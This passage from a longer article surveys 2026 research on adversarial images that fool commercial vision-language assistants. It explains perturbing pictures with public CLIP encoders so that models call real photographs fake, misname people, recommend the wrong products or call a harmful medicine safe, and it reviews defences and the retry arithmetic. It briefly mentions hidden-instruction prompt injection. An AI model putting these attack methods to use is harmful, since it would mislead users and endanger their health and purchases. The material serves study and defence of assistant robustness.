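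The guarantee also covers only the stated norm. LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 41.78% on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable because they describe different attackers. LipNeXt's certificate covers an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each. SortNet's certificate covers changes of up to 8 steps to every value at once, but no larger change to even one value. Neither certificate covers a sticker on the object or a large rotation of the picture.

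Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that issues the certificate rounds its numbers. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, which can leave its matrices slightly non-orthogonal. An operator can guard against this by computing, in high precision, an upper bound on how much each trained matrix can stretch its input, and using the product of these bounds as L instead of assuming L is 1.

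## Attacks on commercial image-reading assistants in 2026

Unlike certified networks, which choose from a fixed list of labels, assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer open questions about any picture a user uploads, and they have no certified guarantee of robustness. In May 2026, Jie Zhang, Pura Peetathawatchai, Florian Tramèr and Avital Shafran of ETH Zurich published *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, which tests how easily small changes to a picture mislead these assistants. The researchers deliberately used a decade-old method to find the least that an attacker could achieve.

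### Transfer from public encoders

These assistants are vision-language models. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a language model writes an answer based on the embeddings and the user's question. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Several versions of CLIP are public.

The Zurich group had no access to the internals of the commercial models. They used PGD to alter each picture until several CLIP encoders gave it an embedding close to that of a chosen target, either another picture or a phrase. They then showed the altered picture to the assistants. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

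These changes probably transfer because they contain faint traces of the target that other encoders can also detect. When the group optimised random pixels towards a phrase, the resulting image showed a recognisable figure and fragments of the words.

In this threat model, the attacker supplies the picture and sometimes the question. The attack succeeds if the assistant gives the answer the attacker wants and people reading that answer notice nothing odd about the picture. At best, the attack is as effective as secretly replacing the picture. No replacement could make an assistant with access to the news name a living celebrity when asked "who died today?", because no picture makes that an honest answer.

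### What the assistants got wrong

The table gives the results of the two largest tests of what the assistants said about pictures. The group didn't run every model in both tests.

| Model | Real event called fake | True person not recognised | Attacker's chosen person named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
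| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 84.4% | 22.2% |

For the first test, the group altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. (The paper says that every model except Claude was fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen's 47.5% is just under half.)

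These figures may overstate how well the attack works, because the photographs really had been altered and the assistants can sometimes detect this. When the group showed three assistants an original and an altered portrait side by side and asked which had been manipulated, all three picked the altered one because of its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore have been a reaction to the noise rather than the phrase. Altering the same photographs towards an unrelated target would have separated the two explanations.

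The second test doesn't have this problem. The group took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine, making 90 pictures. Hiding the true person's identity was much easier than making a model name a particular other person. The models almost never named the attacker's choice at 4/255, but did so much more often at 16/255.

Product recommendations were also easy to change. Asked to choose between a $50 watch and a $440 Casio, every assistant recommended the Casio. After the group altered the photograph of the $50 watch towards a $10,000 Rolex, every assistant recommended the $50 watch. In another test, the group gave OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, a screenshot of Amazon search results with one product photograph replaced by a photograph of a watch-shaped sweet, altered towards an Apple Watch. The agent recommended the sweet as "more premium"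 than the others. Because the test used a screenshot rather than a live listing, it doesn't show whether the picture would have passed Amazon's own checks.

Some of the wrong answers could injure people. With a larger budget of 32/255, five of six models said in all five attempts that a medicine known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy. The group also found that altered pictures could get past automated content moderation.

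The attack failed against every model when the group altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, because the models could still read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked, unless the question directed the model to the text. The medicine needed the larger budget because its box had writing on it. Some of the changes are visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. The group chose the pictures and targets by hand, as a real attacker would. This makes it a fair test of what an attacker can achieve, but the percentages don't apply to pictures in general.

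The group reported the problem to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. The group had received no response when the paper came out, and the paper mentions no report to the other companies.

### Tests on later models

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures to make models mistake them for 1,000 others, then asked commercial models to describe the altered pictures. They counted an attack as successful if another model judged that the description matched the target picture. They tested the later models below in August 2026.

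| Company | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual budget in the Zurich tests, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. GPT-5.6 seems harder to mislead than GPT-5.5. The best older attack succeeded 45.4% of the time against GPT-5.5 and at most 32.3% of the time against the GPT-5.6 models. But attacks improved faster, since the new attack succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than the older ones had against GPT-5.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports no progress in robustness from Claude 4.6 to Claude 4.7, with attack success rates of 69.2% and 76.5%.

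Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports an average success rate of 47.7% on six commercial models at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. At 8/255, the rates ranged from 25% for Kimi K2.5 to 59% for Qwen 3.5. At 16/255, the attack also reduced the six models' average accuracy on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Simple transformations gave little protection. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the attacks' average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best of six defences, a purifier called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%.

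These results weaken the earlier view that such attacks are impractical, because the attacker needs only public encoders and a picture that people will ask an assistant about. However, these are researchers' demonstrations, and the Zurich group describes attacks in the wild as a future possibility.

### Why refusal training does not help

Companies train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and this works when the model recognises a request as harmful. A jailbreak tries to make the model comply with a harmful request, so better refusal training can help against it.

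If the model's encoder represents a dangerous medicine as a vitamin supplement for pregnant women, the model has no reason to refuse, and "yes, this is safe" is an honest and helpful answer given that representation. Training the model to be more honest or more careful about harm would not change the answer, because the error occurs in the encoder, before the model generates a response.

Refusing to answer can protect a model from an altered image if the refusal doesn't depend on what the image shows. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name people in photographs, so the group left them out of the identity test. However, these refusals were not reliable. Both models declined to name the man in an altered article about an arrest but named the wrong man every time in an altered article about an actor's death.

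### Robust image encoders

Since the mistake starts in the encoder, the most direct remedy is to train the encoder adversarially. The easy way is to retrain CLIP on attacked pictures while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, so that it fits into an existing assistant. The FARE encoder was trained this way. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) instead built assistants around encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image collections.

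*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared both approaches in LLaVA, an open assistant. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The attacker had the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
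| Web-scale robust encoder | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the assistant | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The last assistant lost about five points of accuracy on clean pictures and kept three-fifths of its correct answers under attack. The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues gave the same adversarial training to an assistant with ordinary CLIP, its clean accuracy fell to 36.5% and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

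Keeping the embeddings close to CLIP's seems to limit how much robustness a company can gain by replacing the encoder without retraining the assistant. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) presents a newer method of fine-tuning the encoder, which beat FARE by only 1.4 points on question answering at a perturbation size of 8/255. To get the larger gain, a company would have to train its assistant around a new encoder.

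Robust encoders also have drawbacks that may not show in an average score. When LLaVA answered questions about text in unattacked pictures, its accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with the web-scale encoder and 31.0% with FARE. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested natural variations in pictures, without optimised perturbations, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases.

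An outsider attacking a commercial assistant doesn't have its weights, so a robust encoder might do better against such an attack than in these tests. Random noise might help for the same reason. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise to each picture raised the ordinary assistant's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust ones, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. The noise did not protect against a fully white-box adaptive attacker, and neither result comes from a commercial assistant.

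### Protections around the model

An assistant that describes what it sees gives the user a chance to notice a mistake. When the Zurich group altered a photograph of worn-out shoes so that it would be read as a pair of Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the worn-out shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which the picture did not show. In another case, a long answer about a painkiller named a different medicine. But an attacker who writes the question can prevent such descriptions by asking for a one-sentence answer, so the platform would have to add one whatever the question asks for. The evidence so far consists of single examples, and the group did not test whether users notice the mistakes.

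Software can also look for inconsistencies. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that rephrases the question, splits it into smaller ones and combines the answers. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) first check whether the model's interpretation of a picture changes when they transform it slightly. They use a powerful language model only if the answers conflict, so most clean pictures skip that step. Both methods depend on the attack failing in some versions of the picture or question. They offer less protection against an attack that survives JPEG compression nearly intact, because the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

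Letting the assistant search the web is no substitute for a defence against altered images, because the search can seem to confirm the assistant's mistake. For one altered portrait, Google's reverse image search returned results about the wrong person.

A camera could attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, tying it to the device that took it. Anyone who later changed the pixels could not produce a valid signature for the result. Ordinary resizing and compression also change pixels, so researchers are developing proofs that a picture has undergone only permitted edits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* calls this a hypothetical solution. It would suit new press photographs best. It can't authenticate a moon-landing photograph from 1969, and it helps with product listings only if the shop rejects unsigned pictures. A seller might also photograph an altered print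 with a signing camera and get a valid signature for the new photograph.

Platforms can also limit how far people rely on the answers. The Zurich group suggests labelling them as possibly manipulated, limiting their spread and publicising corrections. There is reason to do this even without attacks, because Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims. However, people who stop using assistants may turn to something worse. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. Stricter limits therefore make most sense where a wrong answer could do serious harm and depends on one picture, as with medicines,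 wild mushrooms and purchases by an agent.

### Can an attacker simply keep trying?

The Zurich group argues that even a defence that stopped 95% of attacks would not be enough. An attacker could try other pictures and targets, test them privately through a paid interface or a second account, and publish only one that works. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 40% after ten attempts, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50.

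Attempts may not be independent, though. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports figures for a different attack, which hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.9% with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. It would have been about 25% with ten independent attempts. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones mostly failed.

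Whether the defence works also depends on what the 5% refers to. If one altered picture in 20 fools the assistant nearly every time, an attacker will find it in private testing, and the defence fails as the group predicts. If every altered picture fools the assistant in one answer out of 20, a success in private testing is luck, and the published picture will still fail 95% of the time. Adding fresh noise to each input could move a system towards the second case, but an attacker whose picture reaches thousands of users would still mislead some of them.

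In the photograph test, Claude called the events fake in only 37.5% of its answers, but at least seven of the eight photographs fooled it at least once in five attempts. That is about the number expected if every photograph had a 37.5% chance of fooling it on each attempt. This suggests that much of Claude's apparent resistance was luck from one answer to the next, and asking again was often enough to get the wrong answer.

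The retry argument is strongest for attackers who can use any picture and any false story, and weaker for a seller who has to promote one watch and has fewer pictures and targets to choose from. For now, attackers need far fewer attempts than the argument allows for, since even the best defence in Jia and colleagues' tests stopped only about 41% of attacks.
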